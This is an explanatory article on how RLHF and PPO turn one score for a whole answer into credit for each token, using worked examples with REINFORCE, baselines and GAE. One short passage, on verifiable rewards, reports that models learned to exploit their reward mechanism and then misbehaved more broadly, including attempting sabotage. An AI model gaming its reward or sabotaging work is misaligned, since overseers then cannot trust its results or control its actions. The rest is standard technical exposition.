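# How sequence-level rewards train a language model: credit for earlier tokens in PPO, and penalties compared with imitation

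## Language models, demonstrations and rewards

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers first train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it on examples of good answers. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, they have the model write its own answers, score each one, and adjust the network so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is usually a single number for the whole answer, which may be thousands of words long.

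The first question is how a score that arrives after the last word can change the probability of a word near the beginning. The second is what the score adds to good examples. Examples only show a model what to write, while reinforcement learning also penalizes the model's own failures, and it is not obvious what the model learns from those penalties that it would not learn from good examples.

### Tokens and probabilities

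Language models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network takes in the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token written so far, and outputs a raw number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(token | prefix) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

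Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities must add up to 1, so one token can gain probability only if another loses it.

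To write text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, and then gives "the" a probability of 0.75 after "all", the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.75 = 0.33. For an answer of a thousand tokens, the product is tiny. Programmers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, the refresher for a course on this kind of training, that a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store, and that sums are easier to differentiate. Each token contributes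 its own term to the sum, so a training method can, at least in principle, change each token's probability by a different amount.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to change what a model writes is imitation training, which the literature calls supervised fine-tuning or SFT. People, or other models, write demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a good answer to it. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make those answers more probable, by minimising their negative log-likelihood:

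loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, though the model also uses the prompt to predict them. The demonstrator's token adds more to the loss when the model gave it a lower probability. In the four-word example, a demonstration that continues with "all" adds −log 0.44, or 0.82, and one that continues with "that" adds 2.53.

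Jurafsky and Martin describe the target for this loss as a distribution that puts probability 1 on the token that actually came next and 0 on every other token. The loss therefore treats every token of a demonstration as correct, including an arithmetic slip or a date that the demonstrator misremembered. A good synonym gets the same 0 as gibberish. The target also doesn't distinguish the step that made a solution work from the filler around it. Whoever assembles the data can leave out bad demonstrations, but the loss cannot penalize any that are included.

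Imitation training also differs from actual use in the text that the model has to continue. During training, the program always supplies the demonstration's earlier tokens as the prefix, even where the model would have written something else, a procedure called teacher forcing. In actual use, the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's judgments of the model's own answers. The standard account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI trained its text predictor GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT.

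The researchers first trained the model to imitate demonstrations. About 40 contractors supplied answers for a training set of some 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained on it for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass, but further passes still raised people's ratings of the model's answers. How closely a model matches the demonstrators token by token was evidently an imperfect measure of how much people like its answers.

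The next stage was to collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Training fits that number to the rankings with this loss on each pair:

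loss = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one point gives about 73%. The loss depends only on these gaps, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A negative reward therefore means that an answer scored below that average, not that the answer was wrong.

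The scores are also noisy. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in the training data.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights. Evaluators preferred the finished model's answers to those of the largest imitation-trained model about 73% of the time. That is a sizeable gain over demonstrations alone, but it doesn't isolate the value of penalties, because the finished model had also been trained on many more prompts and, through the reward model, on many new human judgments.

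### What changes when the signal is a score

Lambert maps the vocabulary of reinforcement learning onto text. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. Training aims to maximise the expected reward of answers that the policy itself produces. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) takes this objective as the common starting point for PPO and its successors.

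A demonstration gives the model a target for every token, but a score for the finished answer doesn't give it a target for any of them. We also can't use ordinary differentiation to trace the score back through the random draw that picked each token. The last stage of training therefore needs its own methods.

A program can compute the score instead of a reward model. For mathematics, it can extract the final answer and compare it with the known solution; for code, it can run tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the name to the November 2024 report on the open model Tülu 3. A typical checker gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. It avoids the disagreements of human raters, but it ignores how the model reached its answer, so a sound derivation with a slip in the last line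 gets 0 and a lucky guess gets 1. Models can also learn to exploit the reward mechanism. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in realistic coding environments where models that learned to do this went on to misbehave more broadly, including attempting sabotage.

The model being trained generates the answers, regardless of what scores them. Strictly defined, on-policy data is text sampled from the model with exactly its current weights. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* also records a looser usage that includes answers from a slightly earlier version of the same model. In practice, most training falls between the two. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, developers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch of answers before sampling a new one, because waiting for perfectly fresh text would slow training badly.

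On-policy data lets training act on the mistakes a model actually makes, which demonstrations may never contain. However, a model can earn a reward only for something it sometimes writes. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing a specific film quotation, with no credit for near misses. Qwen2-7B, which started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. A model that had first had imitation training on the quotation learned quickly. Clay and colleagues also found that a graded score, with partial credit for near misses, could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. The obstacle was therefore the all-or-nothing score, not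 reinforcement learning itself. Imitation training avoids this obstacle because it can raise the probability of a token the model would almost never sample.

### Keeping the model close to where it started

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well and read badly. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after imitation training. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

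KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all outcomes of p × log(p / q)

In practice, the program estimates this penalty from the tokens the policy has just written. Suppose the reference model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the policy now gives it 0.80. The penalty for writing "all" is then log(0.80 / 0.44), about 0.60, times a coefficient β that sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty on a single token is negative when the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does, but the average over everything the policy might write is never negative.

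Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty to each token, so even in the original recipe some of the signal came before the end of the answer. The penalty is less common when a checker supplies the reward, and Lambert notes that many projects that train reasoning this way turn it off entirely. A plausible reason is that an exact-match test is harder to exploit than a learned score, although the coding experiments suggest that this depends on the checker.

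The KL divergence tracks distance from the reference model. Another quantity, entropy, tracks how spread out the policy's own probabilities are:

H(p) = −(sum over all tokens of p × log p)

The four-word distribution above has an entropy of about 1.21. The maximum for four words is 1.39, when all are equally likely. Putting a probability of 0.95 on "all" and 0.05 on "the" would lower the entropy to 0.20. Low entropy is fine if the model has settled on the right token, but it can be a problem during training, because a policy that writes nearly the same answer every time leaves no different answers whose scores can be compared. Zhang and colleagues list entropy collapse among the failures that interrupt learning in large runs.

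### The algorithms in use in 2026

PPO was the standard choice for RLHF after InstructGPT. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the finished answer's reward from each prefix. Much work on reasoning has since moved to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on one of the leading Chinese open models, describes training a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first on demonstrations and then with GRPO.

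They then merged the experts by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's full set of next-token probabilities at every position. This combines the on-policy data of reinforcement learning with the token-by-token targets of imitation. Lambert and Timbers found the same pattern in MiMo Flash v2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but not in GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 or MAI-Thinking-1, which use other sequences of reinforcement learning and imitation. Distillation has not replaced rewards, since the teachers acquire their skills through reinforcement learning. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still describes verifiable rewards as the standard way to make a base model reason well in a single domain.

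Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EasyPPO* that PPO's critic could become more valuable as answers grow longer, because it estimates at every token how well the answer is going. They also found that the critic was a major source of instability, and that three changes to its training kept PPO stable on coding, mathematics and search tasks.

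## How one score for a whole answer changes the probability of each token

The imitation loss is easy to differentiate. It is computed from the token probabilities, which are computed from the network's weights, so software can work out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. A reward can't be differentiated this way, because the scorer receives finished text, and that text depends on the weights only through a series of random draws.

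Suppose the program draws a token by picking a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "all" if the number is below 0.44. A tiny change in the weights might move that cut-off to 0.4401. For almost every random number, the text and its score stay the same, so the derivative is zero. For the few numbers between 0.44 and 0.4401, the program now writes "all" instead of another word, and the score jumps. Training can't use either a zero derivative or a jump to work out which way to change the weights.

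This remains true even when the scorer is a neural network that software can differentiate. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains that the computation inside the language model is differentiable from one position to the next, and only the drawing of a token interrupts it. Some researchers avoid the interruption by not choosing a single token. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), the model reasons with weighted mixtures of the vectors that represent tokens, plus random noise. But a user needs an answer made of definite words, and a test suite can't run code in which a symbol is 60% one token and 40% another.

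### The log-derivative trick

The usual solution is to differentiate the probability of each answer instead of its score. As Feng explains in *Training LLMs using RL*, the weights have no influence on what score a given answer gets, only on how often the model writes it. The expected reward, J, adds up the scores of all possible answers in proportion to their probabilities:

J = sum over all answers y of P(y | x) × R(y)

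Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to every weight in the network. R(y) is a fixed number for each answer, so the gradient only affects the probability:

∇J = sum over all answers of R(y) × ∇P(y | x)

This is correct but unusable, because nobody can list all possible answers. A program can estimate an average over answers by sampling some, but for that each term needs a factor of P(y | x). The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies it:

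∇log P(y | x) = ∇P(y | x) / P(y | x), so ∇P(y | x) = P(y | x) × ∇log P(y | x)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = sum over all answers of P(y | x) × R(y) × ∇log P(y | x)

which is the average of R(y) × ∇log P(y | x) over answers that the model itself writes. Finally, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

∇J = average of R(y) × [∇log P(y₁ | x) + ∇log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ∇log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

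This formula leads to the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. The program samples an answer, scores it, adds up the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, multiplies the sum by the score, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

The part in square brackets is the gradient that imitation training would use if the model's own answer were a demonstration. When a checker scores each answer 0 or 1, plain REINFORCE therefore trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and incorrect answers contribute nothing to the gradient.

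### Earlier rewards and baselines

Two changes to REINFORCE can reduce its noise without altering the average gradient. Both rest on the fact that the probabilities at any prefix add up to 1, whatever the weights are:

sum over all tokens a of P(a | prefix) × ∇log P(a | prefix) = sum of ∇P(a | prefix) = ∇(1) = 0

A token's gradient thus averages to zero over the possible draws, and still does if we multiply it by any number fixed before the draw.

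Rewards that came earlier are numbers of this kind. If a grader scores each step of a solution, the score for step one is already settled when the model writes step three, so it can be left out of the weight on step three's tokens. What remains is called the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from the current token onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Jang (2026), correcting his own remarks in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that keeping the earlier rewards only makes credit assignment harder, because it adds noise that the current token did not cause.

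When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, every token has the same reward-to-go. *PAMT* (2026), which trains models to translate, shows this for GRPO. The whole reward is placed on the last token and counts in full for every earlier token, so the first word of a proof gets the same weight as the last. PAMT changes this by also rewarding each step of the translation process and dividing that reward evenly among the step's tokens.

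In RLHF, the per-token KL penalty can give tokens in the same answer different weights, since a token's reward-to-go can exclude the penalties on earlier tokens. Some methods sum the penalties and include the total in the answer's score, which makes the weights equal again. In other applications of reinforcement learning, a discount factor reduces the weight of rewards that come much later. Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF implementations set this factor to 1, which means no discount, because there is no good reason to give an answer's early words less credit for its quality.

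The other change is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that the weight becomes R(y) − b. *ARCA* (2026) states that the baseline must not depend on the token the program drew. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each answer. If three answers out of four are correct, the wrong one has a baseline of 1 and a weight of −1, and each correct one has a baseline of 2/3 and a weight of +1/3. Subtracting the mean of all four rewards gives weights of −0.75 and +0.25, which are three quarters of the RLOO weights. A baseline can also vary from prefix to prefix, as the one from PPO's critic does.

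Subtracting a baseline from the reward can determine whether a wrong answer is penalized, because it changes the weight on the answer's tokens. If a checker scores answers 0 or 1, a wrong answer has zero weight without a baseline, so it doesn't push down the probability of its tokens. Subtracting a positive baseline makes that weight negative, so the wrong answer does push them down. The average gradient is the same with or without the baseline.

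### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt is "Is 97 prime?" and the model answers in two tokens. The first is "So", with probability 0.6, or "Well", with probability 0.4. The second is "yes" or "no", each with probability 0.5 regardless of the first. Since 97 is prime, a checker scores the whole answer 1 if it ends in "yes" and 0 if it ends in "no".

For a softmax, the derivative of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other token's logit, the derivative is minus that other token's probability. "So" has probability 0.6, so its logit gets a push of 0.4 times the weight when the model writes "So", and −0.6 times the weight when it writes "Well". The table lists the pushes on "So" and "yes", first with the raw reward and then with a baseline of 0.5, the average reward.

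| Answer | Probability | Reward | Push on "So", raw | Push on "So", baseline | Push on "yes", raw | Push on "yes", baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So yes | 0.30 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| So no | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Well yes | 0.20 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Well no | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The word "So" is harmless, but with the baseline, training reinforces it when "yes" happens to follow and penalises it when "no" follows. The effect on "So" is zero only when averaged over all four answers. The update to "yes" is positive in every row, since penalising "no" also raises "yes" when there are only two options.

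The baseline doesn't change either average, but it halves the variance of the push on "So", from 0.12 to 0.06, and eliminates the variance of the push on "yes". Baselines in practice rarely reduce variance this much.

Now suppose the first word did matter, so that the model said "yes" 80% of the time after "Well" but still only 50% after "So". The average push on "So" would then be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.072. REINFORCE would gradually make "So" rarer, even though the checker's score doesn't depend directly on that word. In this sense, a score for the whole answer contains credit for each token. Extracting that credit takes many samples, because −0.072 is small next to the pushes from individual answers.

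### How the noise grows with length

A real answer has thousands of tokens like "So", and each contributes its own noise. Let Sₜ stand for the gradient of token t's log-probability. The contribution of one answer is R × (S₁ + … + Sₙ), and its variance is

Var = sum over tokens of Var(R × Sₜ) + 2 × sum over pairs of Cov(R × Sᵢ, R × Sⱼ)

*COPC* (2026) proves this decomposition for answers of varying length, without assuming that the tokens are independent. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 variance terms and 499,500 pairs of tokens, so Jang concludes that the variance could grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

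The variance grows at most in proportion to length, more slowly than in that worst case, if the reward stays within fixed limits, the answers come from the current model, and the typical token's gradient stays about the same size. Whatever the earlier tokens were, Sⱼ averages to zero over the draws of token j, so the product of Sᵢ and Sⱼ also averages to zero for any two different tokens. The expected squared size of the whole sum is therefore the total of the expected squared sizes of its terms, as in a random walk. Multiplying the sum by a reward between −1 and 1 cannot increase its expected squared size.

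Measurements fit this. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) had the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answer one mathematics question 128 times and computed each answer's gradient for the attention matrices of the last layer. The squared distance between an answer's gradient and the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length. They found similar patterns in further examples.

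Even if the gradient's variance grows only in proportion to the answer's length, an answer ten times as long needs about ten times as many samples to average out the noise, assuming the useful part of the gradient stays the same size. Each sample also takes at least ten times as much computation to generate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimated that a single attempt at a task at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 model could do would take more than a million output tokens. If the task is graded pass or fail, that attempt yields at most one bit of information.

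Subtracting a baseline does not always reduce the variance enough to keep training stable. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) reports runs with a group-mean baseline in which the variance stayed high, the gradients suddenly surged, and training collapsed. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) traces the instability of training on long agent tasks to the same kind of noise, with rare tokens contributing a disproportionate share.

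Standard GRPO also limits the influence of long answers by dividing each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer with the same score. A long wrong answer thus gets a milder penalty per token than a short one. He et al. showed that this division also shrinks the updates as answers get longer during training. Their alternative still gives long answers less weight but keeps the total of the weights constant. On an arithmetic puzzle, DAPO, a variant of GRPO, took 1,000 steps to reach an accuracy that it reached in 375 steps with their method added.

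### One action or a chain of actions

A model's answer can be treated as a series of actions or as a single action. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a forerunner of InstructGPT, took the first approach, with each token as one time step. This setup is called a Markov decision process. In the second approach, called a contextual bandit, the model gets a prompt, picks a whole answer from all the possible ones, and receives a score.

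With one final reward and a baseline that is the same for the whole answer, the choice makes no difference to the update. As Jang points out, the reward-to-go equals the full reward at every token, so both descriptions lead to the same formula. They lead to different formulas when the reward or baseline varies within the answer, for example when intermediate steps are rewarded or a critic makes a new prediction at each prefix.

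Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF doesn't need to treat each token as a separate step. The reward model scores only the finished answer, and adding a given token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix, so the intermediate states don't reflect any response from the environment. They also thought that the field worried too much about variance in the gradient estimates. Earlier failures of REINFORCE on language had mostly involved models that started from random or weak weights. A model that has been through pretraining and imitation already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which should reduce that variance.

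They tested this by training Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the ones in the datasets. These are the percentages of comparisons that each method won:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
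| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline for each prefix | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The two middle rows are the closest test of whether partial answers matter. Treating the answer as one action did better by 0.3, 1.5 and 3 percentage points, so the learned per-prefix baseline didn't help here, though it did little harm. PPO's result on the Llama dialogues is harder to interpret because its answers averaged about 16 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO, which may simply mean the run was badly tuned.

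Ahmadian and colleagues also varied λ, a PPO setting between 0 and 1. The lower λ is, the more PPO relies on the critic's predictions instead of the reward the answer received, which reduces variance in the gradient but adds bias from the critic's errors. They tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward was highest at 1 and fell with each lower value. They also found that clipping, PPO's limit on how far one batch of answers can move a token's probability, took effect less than 5% of the time, and that removing it did no damage.

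These were good reasons to simplify RLHF as people practised it in 2024. But the experiments used a context of 512 tokens, and Lambert describes reasoning problems that now take between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tokens per answer. Variance that was tolerable in 60-token answers may be too high in answers that long.

Later work has defended the one-action view on theoretical grounds. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) applies the same reduction to the way DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that scores for whole answers are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even if the true reward is a sum of hidden rewards for individual tokens. An unbiased estimate is right only on average, so each estimate can still be noisy.

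The best unit may also lie between a token and a whole answer. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compared PPO runs with actions of different sizes. Segments longer than a token but shorter than a sentence generally beat whole answers, whereas single tokens and sentences did not.

Treating the whole answer as one action also stops working when the model receives outside input partway through. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes this point about tasks with several turns, where the model might run code, see the output and continue. The output can't be predicted from the tokens, so each turn has to be its own action. Even for single answers, researchers still look for ways to give tokens different credit. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) improves the critic's predictions by showing it other answers to the same prompt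 along with their rewards. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) starts from GRPO's single weight and uses the reward model's gradients to distribute it unevenly over the tokens.

### Marking the bad tokens instead

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in 2020, in response to OpenAI's summarisation paper. According to a comment in the discussion of *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the reward model scores an entire sample, while training requires a measure of how good each token is. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn the score for the sample into a training signal for each token, and nostalgebraist doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary.

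Many errors are in one identifiable place. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, the error is the word "Canada", and a reader can see this from the preceding words alone. If the reader only rejects the whole passage, the rating doesn't record which word was wrong, and training has to infer it from thousands of noisy comparisons. It would be simpler to let people highlight good and bad tokens, then make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. After all, GPT-3 learned to write well from next-token prediction, without reinforcement learning.

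Another commenter suggested that this was OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1, the horizon being the number of steps over which training has to assign credit. nostalgebraist replied that the horizon can't be chosen freely when the only reward comes at the end. If OpenAI had shortened it to 1 and changed nothing else, the last token would have received all the credit, and the model would not have changed elsewhere. A horizon of 1 makes sense only if individual tokens have their own rewards, which the highlighting would supply. The commenter agreed. The disagreement with OpenAI was therefore about what to ask people, and the choice of algorithm followed from that.

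A later experiment suggests that people can do this kind of marking with little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked and disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and to tick boxes explaining why. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. Marking a pair of answers and choosing the better one took 455 seconds, 9% longer than just choosing.

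The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 1634, against 1465 for training on ordinary choices between two answers. That supports the idea that local feedback contains more usable information. The method differs slightly from nostalgebraist's proposal because it trained on the rewrites instead of directly lowering the probability of the marked words. The annotators showed negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this as real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault, but one person's highlights are therefore an incomplete list of what is wrong.

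Reinforcement learning can also use highlighting. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o picks out up to two good and two poor phrases in a summary, which are then used as feedback for training.

The main limit of the proposal is that some faults don't belong to any particular part of an answer. Jang lists helpfulness, the validity of a solution and passing a set of tests as properties that often belong to the whole sequence. A summary that leaves out the main point may contain no bad word to highlight. If a program fails because two functions expect different units, either function could work if the other were changed. An annotator could still mark something, but would be guessing how to assign credit, and the test results would still be reliable only for the program as a whole.

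## How PPO divides the reward among tokens

nostalgebraist wanted people to mark the bad tokens. PPO instead estimates where an answer went wrong from the critic's predictions of the final reward. If the prediction falls after a token, that token takes some of the blame, and if the prediction rises, the token takes some of the credit.

In each PPO update, the current model first writes a batch of answers. The program then scores them and computes an advantage for every token before changing any weights. The same batch trains both the policy and the critic.

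### Sampling and scoring

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with batches of 512 answers. *Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists what the program has to save at this point: the tokens, the probability of each token under the policy and under the frozen reference model, the critic's predictions and the reward. These saved values stay the same for the rest of the update, even as the weights change.

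If a reward model supplies the score, the program takes it from the reward model's output at the end token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) also looked at the outputs at other tokens when they reproduced OpenAI's work on summarisation in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. In one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end token. Training had fitted only the output at the end token, so the earlier outputs are not scores for the partial summary. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end token therefore has no valid score, and the program assigns it a constant −1.

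### A reward for each token

PPO's formulas need a reward at every step. In RLHF, most of these rewards are just the KL penalty for that token, and the last one also includes the score R(y):

rₜ = −β × log[P(yₜ | prefix) / P_ref(yₜ | prefix)], for every token before the last

rₙ = R(y) − β × log[P(yₙ | prefix) / P_ref(yₙ | prefix)], for the last token

P_ref is the reference model's probability. In the earlier example, this logarithm was 0.60 for the word "all", so with β at 0.05, the model gets a reward of −0.03 for writing it. In a summary that Huang and colleagues plotted, the score at the end token was 4.50 and every other reward was a KL penalty of this kind.

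The logarithms for the individual tokens add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer, so the total reward is the score minus a single KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already trained language models with PPO on a reward modified this way. Applying the penalty token by token doesn't change the total, but it shows at which tokens the policy drifted from the reference model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model this way in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and found that the choice of β mattered for performance.

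If a checker supplies the score and there is no KL penalty, every reward is 0 except possibly the last.

### The critic's prediction and the residual

The critic usually has the same design as a reward model, but its output is used at every prefix rather than only at the end token. This output, the value V, estimates the total future reward if the policy continues from that prefix, averaged over everything the policy might write. In RLHF, this total includes future KL penalties.

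The exact advantage of a token is the difference between two averages:

A(prefix, token) = Q(prefix, token) − V(prefix)

Q is the average total reward after the policy writes that token, and V is the average over all the tokens it could write. Because adding a token to a prefix always gives the same longer prefix, Q is the token's immediate reward plus the value of the new prefix.

PPO doesn't have the exact values, so it uses the critic's estimates. This gives the temporal-difference residual, δ:

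δₜ = rₜ + γ × V(prefix after token t) − V(prefix before token t)

The discount factor γ is 1 in RLHF, so I leave it out below. The program sets V to 0 after the last token because no more reward can come. Shen and colleagues note that if the program cuts an answer off early, it instead uses the critic's last prediction as an estimate of the remaining reward.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes "It is Sydney." in four tokens, counting the full stop. The checker gives 0, and there is no KL penalty. The critic's predictions before the four tokens are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. Neither "It" nor "is" commits the model to a city, so the prediction stays at 0.7. After "Sydney" it drops to 0.1. It stays above 0 because the model might still correct itself instead of ending the answer with a full stop.

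The residuals are therefore 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for "It", 0 for "is", 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 for "Sydney", and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 for the full stop. They add up to −0.7, which is the reward of 0 minus the critic's initial prediction of 0.7. When γ is 1, the residuals always split this difference among the tokens, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

### Combining the residuals

If the critic were perfect, each residual would be the exact advantage of its token and PPO could use it directly. With a real critic, it can be safer to look further ahead and rely more on what actually happened. We could use one real reward and then the critic's prediction, or two real rewards and then the prediction, and so on:

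Looking one step ahead: rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t) = δₜ

Looking two steps ahead: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + V(after token t+1) − V(before token t) = δₜ + δₜ₊₁

Each further step adds one more residual. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined all of these estimates instead of picking one. Their method, GAE for short, is a weighted average in which each estimate has λ times the weight of the one before, where λ is between 0 and 1. The one-step estimate has a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, and so on. The residual that comes l tokens later is part of every estimate that looks at least l + 1 steps ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to λ to the power l. The average therefore simplifies to

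Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … + λⁿ⁻ᵗδₙ

The program computes the advantages backwards from the last token, using Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁ and taking the advantage after the last token as zero. For the Sydney answer with λ at 0.95, the full stop has an advantage of −0.1. "Sydney" has −0.6 + 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.695, "is" has 0.95 × (−0.695) = −0.66, and "It" has −0.63.

| | It | is | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
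| Critic's value before the token | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.66 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before the token. All three words get the same negative advantage, since the critic predicted 0.7 before each of them. The negative advantages on "It" and "is" are noise that averages out over many answers, like the pushes on "So" in the earlier example.

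With λ at 0, a token is penalised only for the drop in the critic's prediction right after it. "It" and "is" have zero advantage, so this answer neither reinforces nor penalises them, and "Sydney" receives most of the penalty.

With λ at 0.95, "Sydney" gets the largest penalty, and the penalty on "It" is 90% as large. Because the answer is so short, these penalties are close to what λ = 1 would give.

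Setting λ to 0 looks best here only because I gave the critic sensible predictions. Suppose instead that the critic hadn't learned the capital of Australia and predicted 0.7 before all four tokens. Then the only nonzero residual would be −0.7 at the full stop. With λ at 0, training would penalize the full stop and not "Sydney" until the critic improved. With λ at 0.95, the advantages would be −0.60, −0.63, −0.67 and −0.70, so "Sydney" would be penalized too. With λ at 1, all four advantages would be −0.7.

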